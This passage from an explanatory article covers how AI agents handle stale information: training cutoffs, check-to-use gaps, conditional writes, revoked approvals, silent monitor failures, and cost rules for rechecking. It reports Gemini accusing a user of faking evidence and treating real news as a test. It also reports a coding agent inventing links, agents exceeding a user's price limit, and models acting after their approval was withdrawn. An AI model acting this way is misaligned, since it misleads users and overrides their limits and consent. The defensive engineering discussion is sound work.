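A date in the prompt does not change what a model knows either. Qian and colleagues told GPT-5 to answer as if it were the end of the month before each fact. The share of answers in which it claimed to already know the outcome fell from 39% to 1%, but its accuracy barely moved, from 76% to 75%. In *Can LLMs Be Constrained to the Past?*, Asai, Lin and colleagues (2026) told Llama 3.3 70B to ignore everything after a given date, then asked whether certain historical events from after that date had ever occurred. It correctly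 said no only 72% of the time. Asking the model to restate the cutoff, and then to recall relevant facts with their dates, raised this to about 90%.

The date also affects tasks unrelated to time. *The Date You Didn't Set* (Zahran, Fouda and Khasawneh, 2026) tested six open models on general knowledge, mathematics, instruction following and programming, changing only the date in the system prompt. Across pairs of dates from 2024 to 2026, a median of 6.6% of answers switched between correct and incorrect. Most of the switches canceled out, so overall accuracy typically changed by about 2 percentage points. Moving the date by one day switched 4.3% of answers, about as many as changing the batch size did. The effect therefore looks more like general sensitivity to small changes than a misunderstanding of time.

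Some dates reduced accuracy far more in two Llama models. Zahran and colleagues searched about 3.7 million date strings for the ones that changed the output most. Llama 3.2 3B lost up to 21 points of accuracy on instruction following with a date in 1963, and Llama 3.1 8B lost 36.5 points on general knowledge with a date in the year 3846. Most of the smaller model's new errors on these two kinds of task were refusals. The models' output often included objections that the date did not fit their cutoff, which the Llama template prints just above the date.

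Only particular combinations of day, month and year harmed Llama's performance, and all of them lay far outside 2024 to 2026. When the researchers fixed the day at July 14 and tried other years, Llama 3.1 8B never lost more than 5.2 points on mathematics or general knowledge. January 1, 1970, a date that computers often show after a clock failure, had about the same effect as a random date. But even a wrong date that causes no refusals makes the agent misjudge how old its knowledge is. Llama 3.1's template also does not read the computer's clock, so developers cannot assume that the date is set automatically.

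### Rejecting true news as fake

A model can also make the opposite error, relying too heavily on its training and rejecting correct new information. The best-known case is AI researcher Andrej Karpathy's test of Google's Gemini 3 on November 17, 2025, a day before its release. The model kept giving the year as 2024. VOI's *Gemini 3 Surprised Now 2025, This Is The Cause* reports that when Karpathy offered proof, the model's replies accused him of using fake images and search results. Digital Watch's *Gemini 3 struggles to accept the year 2025* explains that the model's training data ended in 2024 and that it had no internet access at first. Once Karpathy turned on the search tool, its replies accepted the date and included an apology. News reports agree on these points, but they all rely on Karpathy's own post on X, so this is a single account.

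A search tool did not fully solve the problem. *Gemini's Hypothetical Present* (2026) describes asking Gemini 3 Pro about current events in February 2026 and reading the summaries of its reasoning. The model found correct news reports but described them as satire, speculation or a simulated scenario. In one case it treated the current date in its prompt as further evidence of a test. Its final answers were still nearly always reasonable, because it decided to play along with what it took to be a hypothetical.

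The same belief may do more harm in an agent that carries out tasks. In *Gemini Pro in Antigravity thinks 2026 is in the future*, a user on Google's developer forum describes asking a coding agent to convert a website. The agent offered to add references on a recent war but invented all the links, and explained that it had treated 2026 as the future. The ordinary Gemini chatbot gave the user working links.

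These reports show that the error happens, but not how often or whether newer models still make it. The Llama refusals are the closest measured result, though they concern impossible or distant dates rather than real news.

Under Bayes' rule, an agent that is certain it is 2024 must assign zero probability to an article from 2026 being genuine, and further articles cannot raise that probability. If it accepts that two years have passed, it should expect articles about unfamiliar ministers, products and wars. Some suspicion is still reasonable, because attackers plant false pages for agents to find. But the agent should judge a report by its source and by whether independent sources agree, and give little weight to its own unfamiliarity with the event.

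### A procedure for an agent

The harness can do most of this work before the model answers:

1. Get the date from a trusted clock and pass it to the model with every request.
2. Choose a cautious cutoff. Use a measured cutoff for the topic if one exists. Otherwise, take the developer's date and subtract a margin, such as six months. Do not ask the model for its cutoff.
3. Compute the gap between the cutoff and today.
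4. Estimate how often the fact in question changes, and look it up if the chance that it has changed during the gap is too high for the task.
5. Tell the model how long the gap is and that search results will probably describe events it does not know.
6. If a recent and reliable source contradicts the model's memory, use the source. If no source is available, give the answer with its date, as in "as of early 2026".

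The simplest rule for step 4, looking up only what changes faster than the gap, is too lax, just as a one-week TTL is too long for a fact that changes weekly. The table uses the cutoff of February 16, 2026 and a request on December 5, 2026, a gap of 292 days.

| Average time between changes | Chance of a change, 292 days | Chance of a change, with a six-month margin |
|---|---|---|
| One month | over 99% | over 99% |
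| One year | 55% | 73% |
| Four years | 18% | 28% |
| Twenty years | 4% | 6% |

The formula for expiry times implies that an agent with a tolerance of 5% should look up anything that tends to change within a period about 19 times as long as the gap between its training cutoff and the current date. For a gap of 292 days, that period is nearly 16 years, so the agent should check prices, laws, software functions and the names of most office-holders, but can rely on memory for the boiling point of water.

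## Checking again at the moment of action

A fact that an agent has just looked up can change while the agent decides what to do with it. The interval between checking a condition and acting on it is the check-to-use gap. Security engineers call the resulting errors TOCTOU errors, short for "time of check to time of use".

Suppose an agent looks after a company's sales database. Every night, one program makes a snapshot (a copy of the data as it stood at midnight) and another program validates it. The agent promotes valid snapshots, which means that the company's reports start using them. One morning goes as follows:

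| Time | Event | Snapshot's record afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 10:00:00 | The agent reads the record and begins to plan | Validation passed, version 1 |
| 10:00:30 | The validation program discovers missing orders and revokes its verdict | Validation failed, version 2 |
| 10:00:40 | The agent promotes the snapshot | Validation failed, promoted, version 3 |

The promotion succeeds without an error message, and the reports leave out the missing orders. An expiry time would hardly have helped, because the agent's information was only 40 seconds old.

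### What a second read achieves

Reading the record again just before promoting the snapshot shortens the gap but doesn't close it, because the second read and the write are still separate requests. If the validation status changes once an hour on average, the chance of a change is about 1.1% in a gap of 40 seconds and 0.003% in a gap of 0.1 seconds. An agent that made 100,000 writes with the shorter gap would still act on a changed status about three times, and an attacker who can time the change could make this happen much more often.

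Agents that use a web browser often have no better option than to check the page again just before acting. Jiang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Atomicity for Agents*, tested ten open-source agents on 14 cases in which a page changed while the agent was planning. Seven agents clicked at screen coordinates and hit the wrong target when an advertisement or pop-up moved into place. The other three selected page elements by name and avoided that error. But all ten went ahead with buying a ticket when its price rose from $500 to $700, although the instruction set a limit of $600.

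Jiang and colleagues then added a monitor to one of the agents. It records changes to the page during planning and cancels the action if it finds any just before the click. Over ten runs of each of the 14 cases, the agent failed in every case without the monitor and in none with it. A reminder in the prompt to watch for page updates made no measurable difference. The monitor reduced the gap from about 10 seconds to 0.13 seconds, but it can cancel actions needlessly because many pages constantly load new advertisements. Browsers have no command for "click only if this part of the page is unchanged", so Jiang and colleagues propose that browser makers add one.

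### Conditional writes

A database can close the gap completely. In a conditional write, the system that holds the record tests the condition and makes the change in one indivisible step. In SQL, the standard database language, the agent's promotion could be:

UPDATE snapshots SET promoted = true WHERE id = 7 AND validation = 'passed'

No other write can come between the test and the change. If the revocation arrives first, the condition is false and the database changes nothing. If the promotion arrives first, the snapshot was still valid at that moment, and the validation program has to deal with a promoted snapshot when it revokes its verdict.

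When an SQL update changes no rows, the database reports a count of zero rather than an error. The harness has to check that count, or the agent may believe it promoted the snapshot.

Processors have a similar instruction, called compare-and-swap. The program supplies an expected value and a new one, and the processor stores the new value only if the current value equals the expected one. The test still passes if the value has changed and then changed back. If the check compares only validation status, a snapshot that failed validation and passed again after a repair would look unchanged, even though its contents are different.

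A version token, a number or code that changes whenever the record does, avoids this problem. The agent reads version 1, plans without locking anything, and asks the database to make the change only if the record is still at version 1. This is called optimistic concurrency control because it assumes conflicts are rare. Locking the record during planning instead would make every other program wait 40 seconds for the model.

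When many agents want to change the same record, the optimistic method wastes most of their work. In *Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects*, Santos-Grueiro (2026) ran 600 bursts in which 16 programs tried to change one record at once. In every burst, one write succeeded and the version check stopped the other 15.

### Web services and file edits

Web services can use version tokens through HTTP. The server attaches a token called an ETag to each record it sends. To change the record, the client sends the ETag back in an If-Match header, and the server refuses with status 412 if the record's ETag has since changed. According to the official specification for conditional requests, edited by Fielding, this check is meant to prevent "lost updates", in which one client accidentally overwrites another's work.

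Servers do not have to support If-Match, as Thomson (2025) confirmed on the HTTP working group's mailing list. A server that ignores the header makes the change unconditionally, and its reply looks like one from a server that compared the tags. After a refusal, the agent has to read the resource again. http.dev's reference page *if match* warns that repeating the original request with the original tag fails every time.

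Coding agents have the same problem with files. A user or a formatting program may change a file after the agent has read it. According to *Why Claude Code's Edit Tool Doesn't Mangle Your Files*, Anthropic's coding agent compares the file's modification time with the time of its last read. It does this twice, for different purposes. The first check comes before the agent asks the user for permission, so that nobody has to approve an edit to an outdated file. Ordinary file systems have no "write only if unchanged" command, so the file can still change in the short gap between the comparison and the write, unless all the programs involved respect a common lock. The comparison also applies to the whole file, so a change to line 10 blocks an edit to line 500.

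### How often agents are exposed

Lilienthal and Hong (2025), in *Mind the Gap*, built TOCTOU-Bench to find out how common these gaps are in everyday tasks. They started with the 97 tasks in AgentDojo, a benchmark with a simulated bank, office, travel service and Slack workspace. They removed tasks about attacks on the prompt and tasks with only one tool call, which left 66. They then marked by hand every task in which one call reads a fact and a later call assumes it is still true, such as finding a free hour in a calendar and then booking it. They found 56 such tasks, or 85% of the 66.

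They tested three defenses with GPT-4o as the agent:

- A language model rewrote the user's request to discourage plans that check first and act later. The number of exposed plans fell from 55 to 53.
- A monitor watched for risky pairs of tool calls, which GPT-4o had identified in advance from the tools' descriptions. It recognized 25% of the exposed sequences in the benchmark's own solutions and 14% of those in the agent's plans.
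- A program fused risky pairs into a single tool, so that the model no longer had to think between the two calls. The average gap fell from 1.70 to 0.07 seconds.

With all three defenses, the share of runs with an exposed sequence fell from 12% to 8%, a drop of about three runs in a benchmark of 66 tasks, and the gap became 95% shorter. The 12% may be so far below 85% because the combined test relied on the monitor, which misses most exposed sequences.

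The fused tool reduced exposure the most, but it still makes the same two requests in quick succession, so a short gap remains. If the service supports conditional writes, using one would remove the gap. Lilienthal and Hong measured exposure rather than harm, and an exposed agent makes a mistake only if something changes during the gap.

### Which changes should stop a write

A check that stops the agent after every change is safe, but many changes don't matter. An audit program may have added one to a counter in the snapshot's record, and the snapshot is as valid as before. Zheng, Long and colleagues (2026), in *Stale Does Not Mean Unsafe*, measured how much it costs to confuse the two. They compared three guards, each of which runs in the same indivisible step as the write:

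- The first blocks the write if anything in the system has changed since the agent's read.
- The second blocks it if the record's version number has changed.
- The third tests the safety condition itself. For the snapshot, the condition is that validation has passed, nobody has promoted the snapshot yet, company policy allows the promotion, and the data is intact.

| Change while the agent plans | Any change | Changed record | Changed condition |
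|---|---|---|---|
| Validation fails (version 2) | Blocks | Blocks | Blocks |
| An audit counter rises (version 2) | Blocks | Blocks | Allows |
| A note outside the record changes (still version 1) | Blocks | Allows | Allows |

The study, whose system is called ShiftGuard, covered 16 tasks from job scheduling, data pipelines, file storage and access control. Three small models (Qwen3-4B, Phi-4-mini and Gemma4-8B) made 1,152 decisions each. A change made the action unsafe in 480 of these and was harmless in another 480, and nothing changed in the remaining 192. Zheng and colleagues saved each proposed action and replayed it under every guard, so differences between the guards could not come from the model. Fixed rules, not another language model, scored the results.

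| Check | Unsafe writes | Harmless changes blocked | Tasks completed safely |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 39% | 0% | 56% |
| Separate read before the write | 39% | 0% | 56% |
| Any change | 0% | 100% | 34% |
| Changed record | 0% | 80% | 42% |
| Changed condition | 0% | 0% | 73% |

The third column counts only cases in which the model proposed a write. Testing the condition led to more completed tasks than writing without a check, apparently because some changes meant the job was already done, and blocking the write avoided doing it twice.

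The separate second read did not help in this replay because the changes evidently arrived after it. It worked better in a test on a live database, where one other program was writing at its own pace. With a gap of 0.3 seconds, 4% to 5% of unchecked writes were unsafe, while none of the 800 writes that followed a second read were. A second read prevents most unsafe writes, and a conditional write also catches the rare change that arrives between that read and the write.

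The changed-record guard's 80% rate of needless blocks also depends on the benchmark's design. Of the 480 harmless changes, 384 touched the record the agent had read, and the guard blocked exactly those. On the live database, where the other program rarely touched the same record, this guard needlessly blocked at most 3% of writes, while the any-change guard still blocked more than 90%. A version check is therefore a reasonable choice for a record that few programs write to, but not for one with a frequently updated counter.

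### Why the model should not carry the version number

In one variant of the changed-record guard, the model had to repeat the version number it had read, as it would an ordinary tool argument. This variant let unsafe writes through in 4.9% of decisions. When the harness stored the number and attached it to the write, no unsafe writes got through.

A wrong number usually makes the write fail, which is safe. But if the model read version 1 and sends "2" just after the revocation has raised the record to version 2, the check passes. Leaving out the number is equally dangerous if the service then writes unconditionally. Phi-4-mini made all the unsafe writes in the 4.9%, and they accounted for 14.7% of its decisions. In a later round with more models, the rate ranged from 0.1% for Gemma4-31B to 31.7% for Llama-3.2-3B. Size alone does not explain the differences, since the rate was 0.3% for Qwen3-4B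 and 1.1% for Qwen3.5-27B. The harness can copy the number without error and with no extra effort.

The models' stated confidence also failed to predict which proposals were safe. A safe proposal had a higher confidence than an unsafe one 57% of the time for Gemma, 52% for Qwen and 41% for Phi (chance would be 50%). Like a model's activations, its confidence cannot reflect a change that is not in its context. Asking the same model several times and acting only when its answers agreed worked no better than choosing cases at random. A warning about outdated data had no effect on Gemma or Qwen. It made Phi more hesitant, so Phi proposed fewer unsafe writes but also completed fewer tasks.

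After the guard blocked a write and the models did an ordinary new read, they proposed a write again in 44% of cases. Of those proposals, 32% were unsafe, because the new read could miss the same thing as the first. The guard therefore has to check every retry too.

All the models in the study were small enough to run on a single graphics card, and the changes were simulated. Larger models might make fewer unsafe proposals, but the guards' results depend on the database and the conditions, not on the model.

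### Conditions nobody declared

The third guard is only as good as its list of conditions. Zheng and colleagues removed one condition at a time and measured how many unsafe writes got through:

| Missing condition | Unsafe writes |
|---|---|
| Company policy allows the action | 8.0% |
| The record has the required status | 6.4% |
| Nobody has already done the job | 4.0% |
| The data is intact | 0% |

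The last omission did no harm because another condition happened to catch the same cases. Each of the others let through exactly the hazards that the missing condition was meant to catch, and the guard gave no warning. A version check avoids this weakness because it detects any change to the record, including changes nobody anticipated. A designer may therefore prefer a version check for actions that could do serious damage, even though it will refuse some actions unnecessarily.

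A condition also fails to prevent unsafe writes if the database can't test it together with the write. When the policy was checked outside the write, about as many unsafe writes got through as with no policy check. If the policy is in another table of the same database, a serializable transaction solves the problem, because the database guarantees the same result as if all transactions had run one after another. With serializable transactions, no unsafe writes got through in the study.

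### Permissions revoked before use

An agent's permission to act can go stale like any other fact. Suppose the head of reporting approves the promotion at 9:55 and withdraws the approval at 10:00:30, while the snapshot stays valid. The snapshot's record is still at version 1, so a version check passes and the agent promotes the snapshot without permission.

Santos-Grueiro examined 17 published security flaws in three agent products, all since repaired. In 12, the product did something the approval had never covered. In the other five, an approval stayed in effect after a relevant change. In one case, a user approved running a script, and the product ran it after somebody had rewritten it.

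He also tested whether five models notice such changes themselves. In 18 tasks, a system's owner withdrew an approval or changed a condition after the agent had begun. The prompt allowed the agent to act only while its approval and the conditions behind it still held. The table shows how many runs ended with an unauthorized action, out of 36 per cell except where noted.

| Model | No signal | Notice of the change | Status tool available |
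|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 26 | 15 | 26 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 34 | 10 | 32 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 25 | 1 | 2 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 30 | 0 | 22 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 17 of 22 | 0 of 23 | 17 of 27 |

Fable's totals are lower because Anthropic's service declined some requests. The stronger models respected a change once they received a notice. A tool for checking the status helped only when the model used it, which GPT-5.6 Sol did in 34 of 36 runs and Sonnet in 12.

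Sometimes the model has no opportunity to check. LangChain, a widely used toolkit for building agents, can pause for a person's approval and then run the approved call without rereading the record. In tests where the record changed during the pause, LangChain carried out all 28 affected writes. In matched runs, an added check just before the tool call blocked all 28. An agent's own writes can also invalidate an approval. When the models requested two writes to the same record in one message, the first write changed the record's version, so the approval for the second referred to an outdated version.

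When the approval and the record belong to different services, no single write can test both. Reading both services just before the write leaves the usual short gap. Santos-Grueiro closes it with a reservation, which works much like a lease:

1. The harness asks the approval service for permission to make one exact change to one version of the record.
2. If the approval still holds, the service issues a signed reservation that works once and expires after, for example, 300 milliseconds.
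3. The database checks the reservation and the record's version, makes the change and marks the reservation as used, all in one step.

If the approver withdraws permission after step 2, the change can still go through until the reservation expires. Keeping the reservation short limits this delay. With 16 programs working on different records, at least 99.69% of changes finished within 300 milliseconds. The harness has to request the reservation after the model decides, because a model call would outlast the reservation.

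The same approval must also be both still valid and for the current version. Suppose one person approved a change at version 7 and has not withdrawn the approval. The record is now at version 8, and a second person approved the change at that version but later withdrew their approval. A program that searches separately for "a valid approval" and "an approval for the current version" finds both, although nobody currently approves the change at version 8. *CONTINUITY* (Zheng and Yang, 2026) describes a related design that checks each permit for expiry, revocation and earlier use at the point where the action takes effect.

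### Actions that cannot be made conditional

Many actions don't go through a database that could test a condition first. An email is sent even if the order it mentions no longer exists, and a courier drives to the address on the label even if it is out of date. For these actions, the harness can only check as late as possible or give each approval an estimated lifetime, as the Freshness-Bounded Shield does.

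In machinery, a local controller can shorten the gap between reading and acting. A valve controller can read the pressure a few milliseconds before it opens the valve, while an agent's own reading may be 40 seconds old. But a pressure sensor stuck at one value would mislead the controller too.

A conditional write has a similar weakness because it checks the record, not the world. If the hospital pharmacy's stock system lists twelve boxes, a request to reserve twelve "if at least twelve are left" succeeds even if a nurse took one at 08:01 and nobody recorded it.

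## Checking that the checks still work

If a freshness check stops working, the stale data it would have flagged looks fresh. In March 2020, the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) ordered airlines to guard against this failure in the Boeing 787. The aircraft's computers check the age of messages on the network that carries airspeed, altitude and engine data. According to the FAA's *Airworthiness Directives; The Boeing Company Airplanes* (2020), this check could stop working after 51 days of continuous power. If a network switch then failed, both pilots' displays could show misleading data as valid. If the misleading data was airspeed, the failure message and the stall or overspeed warning could also be missing.

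As an interim measure, airlines had to switch each aircraft's power off and on again at set intervals, which took about an hour. Restarting in time prevents the failure but gives the crew no way to tell whether the check is working.

### Twenty-two silent failures in one agent

*When Errors Become Narratives* (Wu, 2026) follows a personal assistant that has run on a single Mac since March 2026. The assistant runs about 40 scheduled jobs, such as writing an evening digest, and sends the results over WhatsApp and Discord. By June its code had 4,286 unit tests (automatic tests of small pieces of a program) and 827 further checks.

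Over eight weeks, Wu documented 22 failures that stayed silent for between 13 hours and 60 days. Most of the tests and checks passed throughout. A person found about 70% of the failures by reading the output, for example by noticing that a digest looked shallow or had not arrived. The tests found almost none, partly because Wu selected silent failures, and a failure that a test caught was never silent.

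Three of the incidents involved the monitoring itself. In one, the program that ran the checks looked for each check's code under one field name, but 67 checks stored it under another. For those checks, the program ran empty code, which raised no error, and recorded a pass. The fault went unnoticed for months, until Wu deliberately broke a rule to test a new check and the check still passed.

In the 60-day failure, macOS refused a backup to an external drive with a permission error. Wu ruled out six explanations over several weeks. macOS was also blocking the diagnostic tools, which list things like open files and access rights, so they returned nothing, and the software recorded the empty results as normal. The operating system's log finally showed the cause.

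In the third incident, a watchdog (a program that monitors other programs) crashed on an invalid text character and stayed down for seven days because nothing was monitoring it.

The study covers one system with one human operator, so its percentages may not apply elsewhere, and this operator may be unusually attentive. Wu and Anthropic's model Claude built the system, wrote the incident reports and classified the causes, without independent coders. Claude also drafted the paper. The study omits failures that were still undetected when it ended, so the longest silent failure may have lasted more than 60 days. The individual incidents are stronger evidence than the percentages, because the reports are public and the same mistakes are easy to make in other systems.

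### Checks that pass when there is nothing to check

Freshness checks can easily pass without testing anything. Suppose a harness requires that no reading be older than 300 seconds. In Python, a programmer might write this as

all(age < 300 for age in ages)

A check that every reading is recent returns "true" when there are no readings. If the harness deletes old readings, the check will pass once a dead feed's last reading is deleted. A safer rule also requires a minimum number of readings.

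Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj (2026), in *Bounded Loops*, searched their own agent software for checks that pass when the thing they should examine is missing. They found 47, all in code that had passed review. One, meant to catch invented legal citations, built its search from a list of known sources, so it never examined a citation to an unknown one. Hardware engineers have the same problem. *Robust Vacuity for Branching Temporal Logic* (2010) quotes an earlier finding that about 20% of specifications typically pass in this empty way when engineers first verify a new design, and that such passes always indicate a real problem.

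A strict check can also fail if it relies on information from the thing it is checking, which Bhardwaj and colleagues call self-attestation. The refrigerator relay passes an age check because it puts the current time on a reading that has stopped updating. Requiring a minimum number of readings would not help, because the check needs a value that the relay cannot set.

### Alerts that should always fire

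A monitor that reports only problems is silent when all is well and also when it is dead. Many operators therefore add an alert whose condition is always true. Prometheus Operator's *Watchdog*, an alert for the monitoring system Prometheus, is a common example. It works as a heartbeat for the alarm system, since it follows the same route as a real alarm. Allawala, in *Monitoring reliably at scale*, describes how Airbnb uses one:

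1. A rule fires for as long as Prometheus is collecting data correctly.
2. The program that distributes alerts keeps sending this one to a message service at Amazon.
3. A separate alarm at Amazon measures how often the messages arrive.
4. If they stop, that alarm pages the engineer on duty.

An alert like this, sent every minute, could have revealed FirstEnergy's stalled alarm program within minutes in 2003 if something outside the program had been checking that the alerts kept arriving. Yellowbrick's *Always Firing Alerts* describes a setup for the company's database in which the receiver discards the alert to avoid noise. Operators would then need another way to notice that it had stopped.

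An alert that always fires also cannot show whether any other alert works. *Mechanizing the User's Eye* (Wu, 2026), a follow-up study, describes an alert for a complete loss of the language model. The alert could not fire because it searched a log for a phrase that the monitored program had never written. Its unit test passed because the test itself supplied the phrase.

### Probes with a known answer

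An operator can test a check by feeding it data for which the right verdict is known. Meta (2023) built a system called MonMon that inserts artificial measurements and log entries into the company's real monitoring data. MonMon then verifies that the data can be retrieved correctly, that an alert appears and that the engineer on duty gets a notification in time.

An agent's harness could do the same on a small scale. Every ten minutes, it could add a dummy stock record with an observation time three hours in the past. The freshness check should flag this record, and a test notification should arrive. A second dummy record with a current observation time should pass. If the check flags both, it is probably rejecting everything. To test the check for frozen feeds, the harness could add an artificial sensor that always returns the same value.

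The probe should test whether the check detects the problem and whether the right action follows. *Monitor-Validity Failures* (Liao, 2026) used planted data to confirm 18 faults in 11 projects that build safety software for language models. In one case, a detector recognized forbidden text, but the software let it through because the decision to block didn't use the detector's result.

The harness has to remove the dummy records after the check has examined them and before the agent uses the data. Leftover test data can do damage. In Wu's follow-up, automatic tests added fake failures to the system's real records about three times a day for roughly two months.

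### Breaking things on purpose

Planted data only imitates a failure. In a sabotage test, an engineer causes a real one and sees whether the alarm fires. Wu made this a requirement for every new check, which is how the 67 empty ones came to light. A test of a freshness monitor could go as follows:

1. On a test copy of the system, stop the feed and confirm that an alarm arrives within the promised time.
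2. Restart the feed and confirm that the alarm clears.
3. Repeat the test with other faults, such as a frozen value, a wrong clock or a monitor that has lost its access rights.
4. Turn the check off and cause the same faults again. If an alarm still arrives, it comes from another check, and the test has not shown that this one works.

Wu used the last step on a program that looks for invented content in the assistant's output. When Wu turned off the relevant detector, the program missed the fault in all six test cases, so each detector was catching the fault it was meant to catch. But the program's fixed rules caught none of four new kinds of fault.

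Bhardwaj and colleagues ran into the same limit. After they repaired their checks, none of 209 deliberately ruined pieces of work passed. When they ruined the work in new ways, 23.3% passed. Engineers therefore need to keep varying the faults, or they will measure only how well the checks fit the old ones.

They also need to repeat the tests, because a working check can break later. Suppose a monitor breaks at random once a year on average, and nobody notices until the next test, when an engineer repairs it immediately. The formula for polling then gives the share of time that the monitor works, with breakdowns in place of changes and tests in place of polls. The last column of the table assumes that the feed fails ten times a year, independently of the monitor.

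| Time between tests | Monitor working | Feed failures missed |
|---|---|---|
| One year | 63% | 3.7 a year |
| One month | 96% | One every 2.5 years |
| One day | 99.9% | One every 73 years |

### An alarm route that survives the failure

A feed and its monitor often fail together because they share a computer, a network or a password. Meta reports that during Facebook's global outage in October 2021, which lasted more than six hours, engineers could not reach any internal systems, including monitoring. Airbnb found that its monitoring ran on the infrastructure it was supposed to monitor, so the company moved the monitoring to separate groups of computers and gave it its own network route.

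In Wu's study, the program that delivered the assistant's messages was down for nine hours, and three alarms failed to report it. A filter for quiet hours blocked both alert channels, including the one for emergencies. Another program logged a warning but alerted nobody, and a restart script reported success without checking the result. Wu concluded that an alarm must not depend on the thing that has failed, so the assistant now sends alerts about the delivery program over a second channel.

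A monitor's evidence has to be independent too. Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj (2026), in *SuperLocalMemory 4.0*, describe a monitor in their own software that inferred whether a component was alive from output the monitor itself controlled. They conclude that a signal produced by a mechanism cannot reveal that mechanism's failure.

For an AI agent, this means the harness should send a warning about stale data directly to the operator as well as to the model. If the harness only adds the warning to the model's context, people won't learn of it unless the model mentions it.

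### A separate value for "could not look"

If a check can only return "fresh" or "stale", a failure to run has to be counted as one of them. Counting it as fresh hides the problem, as with the blocked diagnostic tools. Counting it as stale raises an alarm about a feed that may be healthy and leads engineers to look for the fault in the wrong place. A third value, such as "unknown", avoids both errors. After the backup incident, Wu changed the diagnostic tools to record error messages separately and to mark denied access as a distinct result.

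Later reviews of the same system found more checks without such a value. One, meant to verify a log, returned "ok" even when the whole log was missing. Another, meant to scan for leaked passwords, reported "no leaks" even when the scanner could not run.

Repeated inconclusive results should trigger their own alarm. *Springdrift* (2026) describes a system for running agents. The system treats errors in its safety tests as inconclusive and notifies the operator after three in a row.

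The model also has to act on the third value. *Search Engines Never Say No* (Chandradevan, Ghosh and Selvendran, 2026) found that when a search tool reported finding nothing reliable, two Qwen3 models declined to answer 97% of unanswerable questions, up from 23%. Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5.5 still usually answered, often from memory. An explicit instruction can help. In *Invariant-Aware Harness Enforcement to Protect LLM Agents from Silent API Failures*, an instruction allowing the answer "cannot be determined" cut wrong answers after a warning from 70.1% to 18.2%.

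### Who watches the last watcher

Every monitor can fail, so each seems to need another to watch it. One solution is to have monitors watch each other. Grafana Labs' *How we use metamonitoring Prometheus servers to monitor all other Prometheus servers* (2021) describes monitoring servers in several regions that do this. A mechanism similar to the always-firing alert protects their alarm route. Airbnb ends its chain with the alarm at Amazon, since another monitoring system of its own would also need a monitor.

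After its 2021 outage, Meta considered running a separate monitoring system on outside computers but decided against it. Choosing in advance which data to copy would have been hard, and engineers would have had to use unfamiliar tools in an emergency. These objections apply less to an outside service that only waits for a regular message, because it needs no copy of the data and nobody uses it to investigate.

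A simple calculation suggests where to stop. Suppose each of n monitoring layers is out of action for a share q of the time on its own, and that a common cause, such as a power failure or a shared password that has expired, disables all of them for a share c. The share of the time during which every layer is down is

c + (1 − c) · qⁿ

With q = 1% and c = 0.1%, this is 1.1% for one layer, 0.11% for two and 0.1001% for three. Adding a third layer helps very little here. Moving the second layer to another company's computers would help more, because it would lower c.

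A person usually makes the final check. Wu's program for finding invented content was meant to automate part of that work. During development, the program had ten silent failures of its own, and its normal operation caught none of them. People found most of them by reviewing code or reading the program's reports critically. Once fully in use, the program raised no alarms in 12 days. Wu did not count this as a success, because the record could not show whether there was nothing to catch or the program was unable to catch it.

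People miss things too, especially if they look only at a status display. One weekly health report in Wu's system stayed green for three months while it tested a backup model instead of the main one, so Wu still spends 30 minutes a week reading what the assistant sends. People are also more likely to notice a missing message if they need it for their work. A pharmacist who orders from the agent's stock list every morning will probably ask where it is on the first day it doesn't arrive.

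## When an agent should refuse to act

Even when every check works, an agent often learns only the probability that an input is stale. It may know that an address is two hours old and that such addresses change about once a week, but it still has to choose whether to use the address, check it again or stop. The right choice depends on how much harm a mistake would do.

### A rule from costs

Suppose an agent books trucks to collect goods from a depot that moves its collection point about once a week. If the agent has the right address, a booking is worth $10 more than no booking. If the address is stale, the collection fails, which costs $1,000. Confirming the address costs $0.50.

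Let B be the benefit if the data is valid, L the loss if it is stale, c the cost of a recheck and q the probability that the data is stale. The agent has three choices:

| Choice | Average result |
|---|---|
| Act now | (1 − q)B − qL |
| Recheck, then act only if the data is still valid | (1 − q)B − c |
| Refuse | 0 |

Rechecking is better than acting immediately when

qL > c

If no recheck is possible, acting is better than refusing only when

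q < B / (B + L)

In the example, the agent should recheck the address once q exceeds 0.5/1,000, or 0.05%. If it cannot recheck, it can still act until q exceeds 10/1,010, or 0.99%, and should refuse after that. Under the earlier formula for random changes, q reaches the first limit after about 5 minutes and the second after about 1.7 hours.

The table shows how these limits depend on the loss, with the other numbers unchanged.

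| Loss if stale | Recheck after | Refuse after, if no recheck is possible |
|---|---|---|
| $10 | 8.6 hours | 4.9 days |
| $100 | 50 minutes | 16 hours |
| $1,000 | 5 minutes | 1.7 hours |
| $10,000 | 30 seconds | 10 minutes |

A recheck often also returns the new value, so the agent can still act if the old one was stale. This lowers the first limit slightly, to c / (B + L).

The rule also assumes that the recheck gives the right answer. If the recheck misses a share m of changes, it prevents an average loss of only q(1 − m)L. For a frozen source, m is 1, so querying the same source again prevents no loss, however old the data is.

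### Estimating the probability and the loss

The harness can calculate q from the data's age and change rate, but the rate may be uncertain. Suppose a fact changes once a month with 90% probability and once a day with 10% probability. Averaging the two rates gives 0.13 changes a day, or one every 7.7 days. This is the right average for short ages, because the chance of a change is then roughly proportional to the rate. A small chance that a fact changes quickly can therefore account for most of the risk. Averaging the two intervals instead gives 27 days, which would understate the risk at short ages.

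The source may also have failed. If f is the probability that it froze long enough ago for its value to be wrong, then

q = 1 − (1 − f) · e^(−ra)

where r is the change rate and a the apparent age. With f at 1%, q is already above the truck agent's limit of 0.99% when the reading arrives. Without a second source, the agent should refuse even if the reading looks one second old.

The loss from a wrong action depends on whether anyone can undo it. If a dispatcher catches 90% of wrong bookings in time and cancels them for $20 each, the average loss falls from $1,000 to 0.9 × 20 + 0.1 × 1,000, or $118. The agent can then act without a recheck for almost 14 hours instead of 1.7.

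The average loss is a poor guide for some irreversible actions. A 0.1% chance of losing $10 million costs $10,000 on average, but the full loss would put a small company out of business. For such actions, and for any that could injure someone, a designer can set a fixed upper limit on q or require a recheck every time, whatever the benefit.

Refusing often only delays the action. If the agent can recheck in an hour and the delay causes a loss of w, it should wait when qL exceeds c + w.

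### Who should decide

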